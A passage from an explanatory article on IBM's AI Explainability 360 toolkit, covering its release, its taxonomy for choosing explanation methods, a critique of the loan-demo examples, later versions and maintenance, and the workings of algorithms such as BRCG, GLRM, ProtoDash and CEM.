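# AI Explainability 360: IBM's 2019 toolkit and its taxonomy of explanations

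## What IBM released in 2019 and the problem it addressed

AI Explainability 360 (AIX360) is an open-source Python library for explaining datasets, machine learning models and individual predictions. IBM Research released it on 8 August 2019. In the accompanying paper, *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, published that September, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) argued that different people need different kinds of explanation, so a useful toolkit has to offer several kinds and help people choose among them. The library began with eight algorithms and has 19 in its latest release, though development had nearly stopped by 2026.

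### Why accurate models are hard to explain

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. For example, a bank that wants to predict whether applicants will repay a loan can train a model on records of past borrowers. Each record contains the borrower's features, which are input variables such as income, existing debt or the number of recent credit inquiries, and whether the borrower repaid. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the known outcomes reasonably well. The trained model then uses a new applicant's features to predict whether they are likely to repay.

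Some trained models are easy to understand. If a bank's loan model is a list of three rules, anyone there can follow it and check a case by hand. But three rules can only express simple patterns, and real data often contain many weak patterns that interact. High debt might matter only for people with a short credit history, and only at certain incomes. Neural networks and large collections of decision trees get much of their accuracy from capturing such interactions. They do this by spreading the calculation over thousands or millions of numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. The bank can print out all of these numbers and still not know why the model rejected a particular applicant. Arya and colleagues note that even experts cannot easily explain many of the techniques behind recent advances in AI.

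### An explanation for whom?

By 2019 lawmakers had begun to ask for explanations of automated decisions, and businesses expected their customers to do the same. In *Introducing AI Explainability 360*, IBM's launch announcement, Mojsilovic cited a company survey in which 68 percent of business leaders thought customers would demand more explainability within three years. Researchers were publishing explanation methods at a growing rate, but Arya and colleagues thought these methods did not meet the demand, partly because nobody had precisely defined "explanation". As a result, regulations were ambiguous, and researchers each solved a problem they had defined themselves.

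The legal works the paper cites illustrate the ambiguity. Goodman and Flaxman wrote in 2016 about European rules and a "right to explanation". A year later, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that those rules, the General Data Protection Regulation, contain no such right.

Why had nobody settled on a definition? The paper's answer is that people in different positions want different things, and it gives four examples:

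- A doctor looking at an AI diagnosis may want to see known similar cases with the same diagnosis.
- A rejected loan applicant wants the main reasons for the rejection, and wants to know what would reverse it.
- A regulator wants to understand how the system behaves as a whole, to check that it complies with the law.
- A developer may want to know where the model is more or less confident, in order to improve it.

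No single explanation could serve all four. A doctor can use a set of similar past patients, but showing a loan applicant five other people the bank turned down doesn't help the applicant see what to change. A regulator can learn almost nothing about the other hundred thousand decisions from advice given to one applicant.

Arya and colleagues use the term "consumer" for anyone who interacts with an AI system and so may need an explanation from it. A persona is a type of consumer with typical needs, such as a loan officer, an applicant or a regulator. The four examples are illustrations, and the paper reports no interviews or surveys showing that real doctors or regulators have these needs. The examples are plausible enough, and the argument depends only on different consumers having different needs.

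### What was in the release

The core of the toolkit was eight algorithms, all of them recent work by IBM Research:

- Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation (BRCG) learns a small set of rules for yes-or-no decisions.
- Generalized Linear Rule Models (GLRM) combine weighted rules into a score.
- ProtoDash picks out prototypes, real examples that represent a dataset or resemble the case at hand.
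- ProfWeight uses an accurate neural network to improve the training of a simpler model.
- Teaching Explanations for Decisions (TED) learns from data in which each answer comes with an explanation, and returns both for new cases.
- The Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) finds what was enough to produce a prediction and what had to be absent.
- CEM with Monotonic Attribute Functions (CEM-MAF) does the same for complex images, using attributes that people would recognise.
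- The Disentangled Inferred Prior Variational Autoencoder (DIP-VAE) learns high-level features from images.

IBM also included two metrics for scoring explanations, a web demo based on a loan scenario, a glossary and a guidance document. Five tutorials applied the methods to credit approval, healthcare costs, images of skin disease, a national health survey and employee retention. The employee retention tutorial used synthetic data because it demonstrated TED, which requires training data that includes explanations, and few such datasets existed. IBM released the toolkit under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits free commercial use.

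AIX360 was the third toolkit in a series, after two that IBM released in 2018. One, AI Fairness 360, checks models and datasets for unwanted bias and offers algorithms to reduce it, according to IBM Research's *Introducing AI Fairness 360*. The other, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, defends models against deliberate attacks, such as inputs crafted to fool them or tampering with the training data. Mojsilovic wrote that AIX360 interoperates with both, so a developer could build one pipeline covering fairness, security and explanation. Combining them may have been harder in practice. Ecosyste.ms' *Trusted-AI/AIX360 issues and pull requests*, a public record of problem reports and proposed code changes, lists a request titled "Version reconciliation with AIF360" that dates from about early 2022 and was still open three years later.

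IBM had commercial reasons too. It already sold Watson OpenScale, a platform for managing AI systems, and Mojsilovic presented AIX360 as a complement to it. On launch day she told VentureBeat that the toolkit was meant partly for businesses that must comply with regulations to use AI.

### The comparison with other toolkits

Arya and colleagues compared AIX360 with eight existing open-source explanation toolkits. The comparison uses a few terms. A directly interpretable model is simple enough to understand by reading it. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. It is local if it covers one prediction and global if it covers the whole model.

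| Toolkit | Data explanations | Directly interpretable | Local post-hoc | Global post-hoc | Persona-specific | Metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIX360 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Alibi | | | ✓ | | | |
| Skater | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| H2O | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| InterpretML | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| EthicalML-XAI | | | | ✓ | | |
| DALEX | | | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| tf-explain | | | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| iNNvestigate | | | ✓ | | | |

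On this basis the paper calls AIX360 the most comprehensive toolkit "across different ways of explaining". It also claims advantages in the toolkit's teaching material for people without a technical background, including a web demo that "appears to be unique", and in its common programming interface for very different methods.

The claim about breadth is fair, but the table counts kinds of explanation rather than methods, and one method is enough for a tick. AIX360's tick for global post-hoc explanation came from ProfWeight, but by the paper's own account the toolkit could not visualise a model's overall behaviour, as DALEX and EthicalML-XAI could. AIX360 also lacked LIME and SHAP, two of the most popular explanation methods, while DALEX had both. Alibi's single tick included contrastive explanations of the kind IBM had published the year before, so one of IBM's eight methods was already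 available elsewhere. Someone choosing a toolkit in 2019 could reasonably have preferred one with fewer ticks.

The "persona-specific" column deserves particular suspicion because the whole paper is about personas. It is based only on TED, which can return explanations in a persona's language because it learns from explanations that people in that role have written. The column does not mean that the toolkit adapts its output to whoever is asking.

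*AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2020), a short journal version, renamed the column "self-explaining", defined as covering methods that can explain single predictions but may not be readable as a whole. The paper gives no reason for the change, but the new label better describes what TED does. The 2020 table also lists 13 rival toolkits instead of eight. One of the additions, modelStudio, has ticks in four of the six columns, so AIX360 now shares at least one of the three columns in which it had been the only toolkit with a tick.

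### Later versions and the move to a foundation

Version 0.2.0 added LIME and SHAP in time for the 2020 journal article, bringing the total to ten algorithms. LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour around that input. SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the features, using a formula from game theory. Neither came from IBM, and AIX360 wraps the code that their developers maintain.

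IBM also gave up formal control. Moore, Raghavan and Mojsilovic reported that the technical committee of the Linux Foundation's AI foundation voted on 18 June 2020 to host all three IBM toolkits. LF AI (2020) announced the completed transfer on 22 September. The organisation, now the LF AI & Data Foundation, accepted AIX360 as an "incubation" project, a stage from which projects can graduate. The robustness toolbox graduated in February 2022. AIX360 and the fairness toolkit were still in incubation when LF AI & Data stopped updating its project table in October 2024.

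The move was meant to attract outside contributors, and for a while this looked promising. Floid Gilbert, a community member, wrote a component for version 0.2.1 that prepares data for the two rule-learning algorithms. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2022), which looks back at the first two years, reported that four outside research groups were adding algorithms based on counterfactual explanations (what would have to change for a different result) and influence functions (which training examples mattered most). All four groups' contributions were due to appear in version 0.2.2 by December 2021.

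That version never came out. The release history in Trusted-AI's *AI Explainability Toolkit v0.3.0* goes straight from 0.2.1 to 0.3.0, and the repository's version tags on nbviewer have the same gap. The four algorithms were not released under a later number either, since none of them is among the methods in 0.3.0. According to the record at Ecosyste.ms, a request to integrate GRACE, apparently one of the four, was still open in early 2025 after about four years. Two code submissions labelled SIF were also still open, while one labelled TIF had been closed after eleven comments without the method reaching a release.

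Version 0.3.0, probably released in 2023, added nine more algorithms. Three of them handle time series, which are sequences of measurements such as sensor readings or prices. Many standard techniques vary one input while holding the rest fixed, which makes little sense when each measurement depends on the ones before it, so time series need their own methods. The other six include Interpretable Model Differencing, which produces rules for when two models trained on the same task will disagree, and RIPPER, a rule learner from 1995. Developers have since added Ecertify, which certifies a region around a case within which a local explanation still holds.

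### Use and upkeep

The 2022 look-back includes usage figures as of 9 September 2021, two years after launch. The GitHub repository had 923 stars (roughly, bookmarks) and 190 forks (copies people make to modify the code). The toolkit's Slack workspace had 261 members. Users had downloaded the package 26,218 times, or about 240 times a week. IBM had also built the toolkit into Cloud Pak for Data, one of its commercial products.

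Interest continued after that. SourcePulse's *AIX360 by Trusted-AI* listed the repository at 1,810 stars in 2026, and DepScope's *aix360* counted 385 downloads a week in April 2026. The download figure is above the early average, though automated systems account for an unknown share of any download count.

Version 0.3.0 of the toolkit was still the latest in May 2026. DepScope scores the package's maintenance at 0 out of 25, and SourcePulse rates the project's responsiveness as "Inactive". These are crude automated ratings, and SourcePulse also shows a code change within the previous two months, so the project has not been completely abandoned. Slow maintenance is not unusual for toolkits of its generation. On the same listing, Alibi had gone a year without an update.

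The toolkit's most practical problem is its reliance on old software. Early versions depended on TensorFlow 1.14, a 2019 release of Google's machine learning library, and users complained for years that this tied them to old versions of Python. Version 0.3.0 addressed this by letting people install algorithms separately. According to PyPI's *AI Explainability 360 v0.3.0*, the package's page on the main public index of Python software, 15 of the 19 algorithms now run on Python 3.10. The other four (CEM, CEM-MAF, ProfWeight and SHAP) need Python 3.6, which Python's developers stopped supporting in December 2021.

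One Python environment cannot hold both versions, and the installation notes list CEM and the rule learners as an example of algorithms that may not install together. IBM's loan demo uses this pair, with GLRM for the data scientist and CEM for the bank customer. Anyone who wants to serve both personas with the current release needs two installations, one of them on a version of Python that no longer gets security fixes.

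## The taxonomy and how each user group finds a method

Arya and colleagues' guide to choosing a method is a small decision tree. Each node is a question about the explanation someone needs, and each leaf lists the AIX360 algorithms that provide it, or has a question mark if the toolkit had none in 2019. The tree is also meant to cover the wider research literature, so researchers can use the question marks to find gaps in the toolkit.

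### The decision tree

In slides for a November 2019 talk, Ronny Luss, one of the paper's authors, set out the tree like this:

- Static or interactive explanation?
  - Interactive: ?
  - Static: understand the data or the model?
    - Data: samples, distributions or features?
      - Samples: ProtoDash
      - Distributions: ?
      - Features: DIP-VAE
    - Model: one prediction (local) or overall behaviour (global)?
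      - Local: self-explaining model or post-hoc explanation?
        - Self-explaining: TED
        - Post-hoc: samples or features?
          - Samples: ProtoDash
          - Features: CEM or CEM-MAF
      - Global: directly interpretable model or post-hoc explanation?
        - Direct: BRCG or GLRM
        - Post-hoc: surrogate or visualisation?
          - Surrogate: ProfWeight
          - Visualisation: ?

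A static explanation does not change in response to feedback from the consumer. An interactive one lets the consumer drill down or ask for a different kind of explanation, for example in a dialogue, until they are satisfied. Every method in the original toolkit is static, so this question does not help users choose among them. The flowchart in an online AIX360 course from Cognitive Class omits it and starts with the choice between explaining the data and explaining the model.

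Explaining data does not require a model. A hospital might want to understand its patient records before training a model on them. It could look at a few representative patients (samples), at how values such as age are spread across all patients (distributions), or at underlying factors that an algorithm finds in the records (features).

A user who wants to explain a model first chooses between a local and a global explanation. For a global explanation, the user then chooses between a post-hoc method and a directly interpretable model, which is one that most consumers can understand as it stands, such as a small decision tree. For a local explanation, the choice is between a post-hoc method and a self-explaining model.

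Local post-hoc explanations divide into samples, which are similar cases, and features, which are the inputs that mattered. Global ones divide into surrogates and visualisations. A surrogate is a second model, usually directly interpretable, that approximates the complex one. A visualisation may show only parts of a model and cannot make predictions.

Arya and colleagues also place well-known methods from outside the toolkit in the taxonomy. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that led to its classification, are static, local, post-hoc explanations based on features. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations are at the same leaf. Knowledge distillation is a global post-hoc method that trains a simple model on a complex model's predictions to act as its surrogate. The empty visualisation leaf would hold plots of each feature's effect on the output and pictures of what the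 layers of a neural network detect. Many such methods existed in 2019, but they found much less work on interactive explanations or on distributions.

### Three people at a bank

In the paper's worked example, a bank decides on loans through a complicated process that is partly data-driven and partly based on business rules. The bank wants to preserve this process as far as possible.

A loan officer who wants to check the recommendation to approve an applicant called Alice can look at similar people who were also approved. The officer chooses "static", "model", "local", "post-hoc" and "samples" in the taxonomy to reach ProtoDash. If the training data include reasons written by past loan officers, the officer can choose "self-explaining" instead of "post-hoc" and get TED, which gives its reasons in the terms those officers used.

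Bob, whom the bank turned down, wants to know why and what he could do about it. He follows the same path as far as "post-hoc". He wants an explanation in terms of his own profile, so he then chooses "features", which leads him to CEM.

A bank executive cares less about individual applicants than about whether the model generally relies on sensible factors. The executive's path through the taxonomy is static, model, global, post-hoc and surrogate, with post-hoc chosen because the model is already in use. The paper calls ProfWeight the natural choice and suggests BRCG, trained on the existing model's predictions, as another option.

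BRCG looks like the better choice because it needs only a record of what the existing process decided. ProfWeight uses the inner layers of a neural network, and a process made partly of business rules may have no such layers. ProfWeight also uses the network to decide how much each training example should count when a simpler model learns the task, rather than copying the network's answers. The executive would therefore get an improved simple model that could still disagree with the bank's real process.

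Bob's path has a similar problem. AIX360's version of CEM needs access to the model's internals, but the tree has no question about access. An earlier survey by Adadi and Berrada, which the paper cites, did sort methods by whether they work on any model or only on one type.

The example reads as if Bob and the others use the tree themselves, but the paper says that more often a data scientist chooses a method with the consumer's needs in mind. That seems right, since few loan applicants could say whether they want a post-hoc explanation. The tree only sorts methods, so it helps a group only if the data scientist has correctly judged what that group needs.

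### The web demo and Robert's case

IBM's web demo replaces the executive in the paper's example with a data scientist, who has to check the model before the bank deploys it. Both want a global explanation, but they reach different leaves of the taxonomy because the executive has to explain a model already in use, while the data scientist can still train a readable one. The demo uses GLRM for the data scientist's model. The loan officer still gets ProtoDash, and the customer still gets CEM.

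The data come from a competition run by FICO, the US credit-scoring company. They describe real, anonymised applications for home equity lines of credit, which let homeowners borrow against the value of their homes. Each record has 23 features and a label, which is "Bad" if the borrower was 90 or more days overdue at least once in two years.

One of the demo's applicants is called Robert. The loan officer sees his record beside those of three similar past applicants. These are some of the rows:

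| | Robert | James | Danielle | Franklin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | – | Defaulted | Defaulted | Defaulted |
| Similarity to Robert (0 to 1) | – | 0.690 | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| External risk estimate (higher is safer) | 78 | 71 | 72 | 69 |
| Satisfactory accounts | 33 | 33 | 37 | 36 |
| Months since last credit inquiry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Revolving debt, % of credit limit | 21 | 17 | 16 | 85 |

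The officer notices that all four people had a credit inquiry in the past month and decides it would be prudent to deny Robert's application for now.

The table could only have shown people who defaulted, so three defaults out of three is weaker evidence against Robert than it looks. The credit tutorial in AI Explainability 360, which covers the same three roles, says that ProtoDash looks for people who resemble the applicant and "receive the same class label". Once the model had predicted that Robert would default, ProtoDash searched only among people who had defaulted. Someone almost identical to Robert who had repaid on time would not have appeared in the table.

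Robert also has a clearly better risk estimate than the other three, and this matters. The tutorial trains BRCG on the same dataset and gets two rules:

- Predict default if the risk estimate is 75 or lower and the applicant has 17 or fewer satisfactory accounts.
- Predict default if the risk estimate is 72 or lower and the applicant has more than 17 satisfactory accounts.

Applied to the table, these rules reject James, Danielle and Franklin and approve Robert. They are only about 70 percent accurate on new cases, so they could easily be wrong about him, but the neural network that the tutorial explains to the loan officer is less than 73 percent accurate. An officer would surely want to know that a simple model separates Robert from the people who are supposed to show why he is risky.

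The paper does not define the similarity scores, so what they measure has to be worked out from the numbers. They are not the share of features that match, because Franklin matches Robert exactly on 7 of the 23 features and Danielle on only 3, yet Danielle's score is slightly higher. Nor are they an average of how close the features are. The paper does give a formula for closeness on a single feature *j*:

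θ_j = exp(−|x_j − x′_j| / σ_j)

Here x_j is the applicant's value, x′_j is the past applicant's value and σ_j is the feature's standard deviation. An exact match gives 1, and no feature can give less than 0. Franklin's average would therefore be at least 7/23, or about 0.30, which is far above 0.108.

The scores are most likely the importance weights that ProtoDash assigns to the examples it selects. The three add up to 0.912, which would fit weights that sum to 1 over a slightly longer list. If so, "similarity" is a misleading name. ProtoDash is designed to pick a varied set, so a person who closely resembles Robert could get a low weight because James already represents a similar profile.

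### Guidance for other groups

Luss's slides also describe four groups of stakeholders, and Arya repeated the list in a 2021 talk:

| Group | Typical question | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| End users, such as physicians, judges and loan officers | Why did you recommend this treatment? | Trust, and possibly insight |
| Affected users, such as patients, defendants and loan applicants | Why was my loan denied, and how can I be approved? | Understanding the factors |
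| Regulatory bodies | Can you prove that the system didn't discriminate? | Fairness for constituents |
| Builders of AI systems | Is the system performing well, and how can it be improved? | Ensuring or improving performance |

The slides don't match these groups to algorithms, and the last two groups seem hard to match. A global explanation can show a regulator which features a model uses, but showing that the model didn't discriminate also requires comparing its results across groups of people, which IBM's fairness toolkit is designed to do. The paper's example of a builder was a developer who wants to know where the model is more or less confident, and no leaf of the tree covers confidence.

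### Starting from the question instead

An alternative is to start from what the consumer wants to ask. In their 2022 look-back, Arya and colleagues describe a financial institution whose data science team wanted to answer four questions about each of its models. The toolkit had at least one method for each:

| Question | Methods |
|---|---|
| Which features generally matter most to the model? | BRCG, GLRM, ProfWeight |
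| Which features drove this decision? | LIME, SHAP |
| What small change would alter this decision? | CEM, CEM-MAF |
| Do similar inputs get the same decision? | ProtoDash |

This list works better for Bob than the tree does because it separates the question of what counted against him from the question of what to change. By 2021 the tree had LIME and SHAP at the same leaf as CEM, so Bob could answer every question in it correctly and still end up with a method that showed him only what had counted against him.

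The last row is less convincing. As used in the loan demo, ProtoDash searches only among people with the same outcome, so it cannot find a similar person who was treated differently. Version 0.3.0 added a better method for this, the Nearest Neighbor Contrastive Explainer. According to Trusted-AI's *Releases*, it finds the closest real example for which the model makes a different prediction.

British regulators have also looked at what people need from an explanation. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the data protection regulator, the ICO, says that the decision, the person, the type of data and the setting all affect what information someone finds useful. The financial regulator, the FCA, tested several ways of explaining algorithm-assisted credit decisions. Explanations centred on the data worked best on average. They helped participants challenge faulty decision logic, such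 as the algorithm ignoring a relevant fact about the consumer, but made them worse at spotting incorrect input data.

The FCA result complicates any scheme that matches explanations to personas. The participants were all judging credit decisions, but the best explanation depended on what had gone wrong, which a consumer usually doesn't know in advance. Giving people more than one kind of explanation may be safer than using the taxonomy to choose one.

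### Cases that fit the tree badly

Arya and colleagues did not claim that the tree was "perfect or complete", and in the 2020 journal version they accepted that keeping it simple risked leaving it incomplete. Some methods fit the tree less neatly than others.

ProtoDash appears at two leaves of the taxonomy because the leaves describe uses of an algorithm, and ProtoDash has two. It can pick examples that summarise a whole dataset or examples that resemble a particular applicant.

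The label "directly interpretable" is more problematic. The credit tutorial applies it to a GLRM model with 36 terms. The external risk estimate appears in four of them, once as a number and three times as a threshold, so a reader has to combine four terms to see its effect. The 2019 paper acknowledges that a model with tens of rules may take real effort to interpret, and IBM added plots to help. A data scientist could interpret the model with those plots. But the paper defines a directly interpretable model as one that "most consumers" can understand, and they probably couldn't understand this one.

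The tree also lists directly interpretable models only under global explanations. But a bank that used the two BRCG rules above could explain any individual rejection by pointing to the rule that applied. Someone following the "local" branch would not find this option, though it may be the simplest one available.

Programmers face a further complication because the code, which is older than the tree, follows a different scheme. Its classes follow the steps of building a model: explaining the data, training an interpretable model, then explaining a finished model. In the code, "directly interpretable" means only that a method uses no surrogate. ProtoDash, DIP-VAE and TED all meet that definition, although none of them is at the tree's "direct" leaf. The code does include the distinction that Bob and the executive needed, between black-box methods, which need only a model's outputs, and white-box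 methods, which also need its internals. CEM, CEM-MAF and ProfWeight are all white-box.

Judging by the categories on PyPI, version 0.3.0 filled none of the three empty leaves. The data explanations are still ProtoDash and DIP-VAE, and the only global post-hoc method is still ProfWeight. Two additions come close to filling a leaf. Interpretable Model Differencing draws its comparison of two models as a tree, which is a kind of global visualisation. PyPI lists it under "global direct explanations", but it works on finished models and so fits the paper's definition of post-hoc. Optimal Transport Matching explains how closely two sentences match and offers the user alternative explanations to choose from, which is a small step towards interaction but well short of a dialogue.

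### New dimensions for language models

IBM returned to classifying explanation methods in November 2025 with a toolkit for large language models. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) presents three methods for explaining a model's text output in terms of its prompt, including any documents the user supplies. A doctor who asks a model about a patient's notes could use them to find which sentences in the notes most influenced the answer.

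By the 2019 definitions, all three methods give local post-hoc explanations, since each explains the response to one input and works separately from the model. The old categories are therefore little help in choosing among them. Wei and colleagues add three dimensions.

The taxonomy further divides black-box and white-box methods by the level of model access they need. Some black-box methods need only the model's output text, while others, which the paper calls "dark-grey-box", need the probabilities the model assigned to possible outputs. White-box methods use either gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input, or the model's attention scores between output and input.

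Input granularity is the size of the pieces of prompt that an explanation refers to. These pieces can be tokens (the words or word fragments that a model processes), phrases, sentences, paragraphs or whole documents, whereas a loan record is usually treated as a flat list of features. Output granularity is the size of the piece of the response that a method explains, which can be a single token or a longer stretch, typically from a few words to a sentence.

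| Method | Access needed | Input pieces | Output explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MExGen | Text alone, or probabilities | Starts with larger units such as sentences, then refines some of them | Phrases or sentences |
| CELL | Text alone | Words or phrases | Phrases or sentences |
| Token Highlighter | Gradients | Starts with tokens, then combines them into larger units | Phrases or sentences |

Access to the model is the dimension most likely to determine which method someone uses in practice. Someone who uses a commercial model through a service that returns only text can run MExGen or CELL, but not Token Highlighter.

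## How the eight original algorithms produce explanations

The eight algorithms return rules (BRCG and GLRM), examples (ProtoDash), contrasts (CEM and CEM-MAF), reasons that people wrote (TED), a better simple model (ProfWeight) and high-level features (DIP-VAE). IBM changed or extended several of them for AIX360, mostly to make them easier to run or their output easier to read.

### Rules: BRCG and GLRM

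BRCG learns a yes-or-no rule from labelled examples. The rule is an "or" of "and" clauses, so the answer is "yes" if all the conditions in at least one clause hold. *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018) gives the example of a rule that classes risk as high if someone has fewer than 5 accounts, or has at least 7 accounts and more than $1,000 of debt.

AIX360's version picks the set of clauses with the lowest cost:

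cost = (missed positives) / n + (covered negatives) / n + sum over clauses of (λ₀ + λ₁ × number of conditions)

Here n is the number of training examples. A missed positive is a "yes" example that no clause covers, and a covered negative is a "no" example that a clause covers. A negative that satisfies two clauses counts twice because correcting the error would require removing both. The last part penalizes complexity, adding λ₀ for each clause and λ₁ for each condition.

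Suppose n is 100 and both charges are 0.001. BRCG compares a rule with one three-condition clause and a rule with two:

| | One clause | Two clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Missed positives | 10 | 5 |
| Covered negatives | 8 | 10 |
| Error cost | 0.180 | 0.150 |
| Complexity cost | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Total | 0.184 | 0.158 |

The longer rule wins. If both charges were above 0.0075, the shorter one would.

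The hard part is the number of possible clauses. With 400 yes-or-no conditions to choose from, there are more than ten million three-condition clauses alone. BRCG uses a technique called column generation to avoid listing them all:

1. Start with a small set of clauses and find the cheapest mix of them. At this stage a solution can use a fraction of a clause, which makes the problem much easier.
2. Work out from that solution how much the cost would fall if each positive example no longer needed covering. Then search for a new clause whose savings on positives exceed the cost of the negatives it covers plus its own complexity cost.
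3. Add any such clause and repeat until the search finds no more.
4. Choose whole clauses from the collected set.

Dash and colleagues used CPLEX, a commercial integer-programming solver, for steps 2 and 4. Arya and colleagues thought its price and limited availability would discourage users, so they wrote a "light" version that uses beam search instead. Beam search starts with short clauses, keeps the best few (five by default), tries adding a condition to each, and repeats. Step 2 needs only a clause that improves the solution, so missing the best one does little harm. But if beam search finds no such clause, one may still exist, whereas a solver that runs to completion can prove that none does.

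The solver often can't run to completion either. Dash and colleagues could guarantee the best solution only for datasets with fewer than about 2,000 examples and a few hundred conditions. They set time limits for larger datasets, as does a follow-up, *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (2021). The FICO loan data, with around 10,000 applications, exceed the size at which they could guarantee the best solution.

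Dash and colleagues compared the solver version with three recent rule learners on 15 public datasets. The solver version had the best trade-off between accuracy and simplicity on seven datasets, and none of the others was best on more than two. Arya and colleagues repeated the test with the light version, which on average did worse than the solver version but better than the other three learners.

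A random forest, which combines 100 decision trees and is not readable, was more accurate than the solver version's readable rules on 10 of the 15 datasets, but always by less than four percentage points.

BRCG only answers yes or no. GLRM predicts a number, such as a probability of default or a year's healthcare costs. Wei, Dash and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Linear Rule Models*, give each rule a weight and add up the weights of the rules that apply:

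score = β₀ + β₁A₁ + β₂A₂ + …

A₁ is 1 if the first rule applies and 0 if it doesn't, and β₁ is that rule's weight. To predict a probability, the model converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. Training penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to zero and removes the corresponding rules.

GLRM also uses column generation. It starts with one-condition rules, then searches for a rule that covers cases where the current model errs in the same direction, such as applicants whose risk it underestimates. After adding a rule, it refits all the weights, so a rule added early can drop out later.

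The one-condition rules are the easiest to read. Those that involve the same feature add up to a step function, which shows how the score changes as that feature increases. AIX360 plots these functions and can list the longer rules separately. The plots leave out a feature's effect in longer rules, so a feature with a flat line may still matter.

On the FICO data, GLRM predicted about as well as boosted trees, a popular method whose models are much harder to read. GLRM's complexity score counts rules and adds a little for each condition. The version tuned for accuracy scored about 52 on the FICO data. On another dataset it scored over 1,200, and a model that complex is impractical to read. Wei and colleagues point out that accuracy usually rises quickly with the first few rules and then levels off, so a model with a few tens of rules may be nearly as accurate.

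On a US survey of healthcare spending, GLRM's readable model explained less than 17 percent of the variation between people. Boosted trees did slightly worse, so the low figure was probably due to the data. AIX360's healthcare tutorial uses the same survey.

### Examples: ProtoDash

ProtoDash takes a target and a pool of candidates, and returns a few of the candidates with a weight for each. When it summarises a dataset, it uses that dataset as both the target and the pool. When it explains one applicant, the target is that applicant and the pool contains past applicants.

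Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, want the weighted prototypes to match the target's distribution, meaning that similar values should occur in similar proportions. This amounts to maximising:

Σ_j w_j μ_j − ½ Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j K_ij

Here w_j is the non-negative weight of candidate j, μ_j is the candidate's average similarity to the target, and K_ij is the similarity between candidates i and j. The first part rewards candidates that resemble the target, and the second penalises candidates that resemble each other.

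Trying every combination would take far too long, so ProtoDash is greedy. It adds the candidate that would raise the total fastest, recalculates all the weights, and repeats. Gurumoorthy and colleagues proved that the result always reaches at least a fraction of the best possible total, a fraction that depends on the data.

A small example shows what the second part does. Suppose there are three past applicants:

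- Anna's similarity to the new applicant is 0.80.
- Ben's is 0.75, and his similarity to Anna is 0.95.
- Cara's is 0.40, and her similarity to Anna is 0.20.

ProtoDash picks Anna first, with a weight of 0.80. Ben would now add 0.75 − 0.95 × 0.80 = −0.01 per unit of weight, because he is so similar to Anna. Cara would add 0.40 − 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.24, so ProtoDash picks her next. The final weights are 0.75 for Anna and 0.25 for Cara. A loan officer would not see Ben, although he is the second most similar person.

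The per-feature closeness score from Robert's case falls from 1 to about 0.37 at a difference of one standard deviation, and to about 0.14 at two. It shows where a prototype resembles the applicant, but ProtoDash doesn't use it to choose prototypes.

In one test, Gurumoorthy and colleagues looked for regular customers of a large retailer who best represented its loyalty-scheme members. Of the 100 with the highest weights, 83 joined the scheme the following year. This is far better than chance, since fewer than 10,000 of the retailer's roughly 80 million customers had joined the year before.

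However, this test measures how well ProtoDash finds similar people, not how well it explains a decision. ProtoDash's formula contains nothing about the model. It can show a loan officer that an applicant resembles past defaulters, but the model may have rejected the applicant for some other reason.

### Contrasts: CEM and CEM-MAF

CEM explains one prediction in two parts. A pertinent positive is a minimal part of the input that is enough to produce the same prediction. A pertinent negative is a minimal addition that would change the prediction, so it must be absent. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, who could have flu or pneumonia. The absence of sputum and chills points to flu. The three symptoms are the pertinent positives, and sputum and chills are the pertinent negatives.

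To find a pertinent negative for an input x₀, CEM looks for the addition δ that minimises:

c · f(x₀, δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²

- The first term is large while the model still favours its original answer. It stops falling once another answer leads by a chosen margin.
- The second and third terms keep the addition small. The second also pushes CEM to leave most features alone.
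- The last term keeps the result realistic. AE is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress typical examples and rebuild them. It rebuilds odd examples badly, which makes this term large. Users can leave it out if they have no good autoencoder.

The constants c, β and γ weight the terms. For a pertinent positive, δ is instead the part of the input that CEM keeps, and the first term is large unless the model gives its original answer from δ alone.

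CEM depends on a base value that stands for "no information". In a black-and-white image of a digit, a blank pixel is an obvious choice. CEM can then explain a handwritten 3 by showing that one more short line at the top would have made it a 5. A loan application has no equivalent of a blank pixel, since a debt of zero is information.

In AIX360, a pertinent negative adds features or increases their values, which also limits the explanations CEM can produce for Bob, the rejected applicant. His explanation might include having more satisfactory accounts, but it couldn't include having less debt unless someone had first recoded that feature so that higher meant better.

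Dhurandhar and colleagues asked experts at a large company to judge explanations for 45 invoices that a model had sorted by fraud risk. The experts accepted 90.3 percent of the pertinent positives, compared with 88.2 percent for the best rival method, a difference of about one invoice. The better argument for CEM is that they also accepted 94.7 percent of its pertinent negatives, a useful kind of explanation that the other methods didn't offer.

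The paper also reports that pertinent positives kept the prediction, and pertinent negatives changed it, in 100 percent of tests. This is expected, because the search keeps only candidates that do so. The result also doesn't show that the changes were the smallest possible, because the search improves δ step by step and can settle on a change that is small but not minimal.

Colour photographs need a different idea of "adding" something, since making a pixel brighter doesn't add anything that a person would recognise. CEM-MAF adds attributes instead. Luss, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, give each attribute, such as a fringe or an oval face, a function g that rises as the attribute becomes more visible. They then replace CEM's penalty on changed pixels with two new terms:

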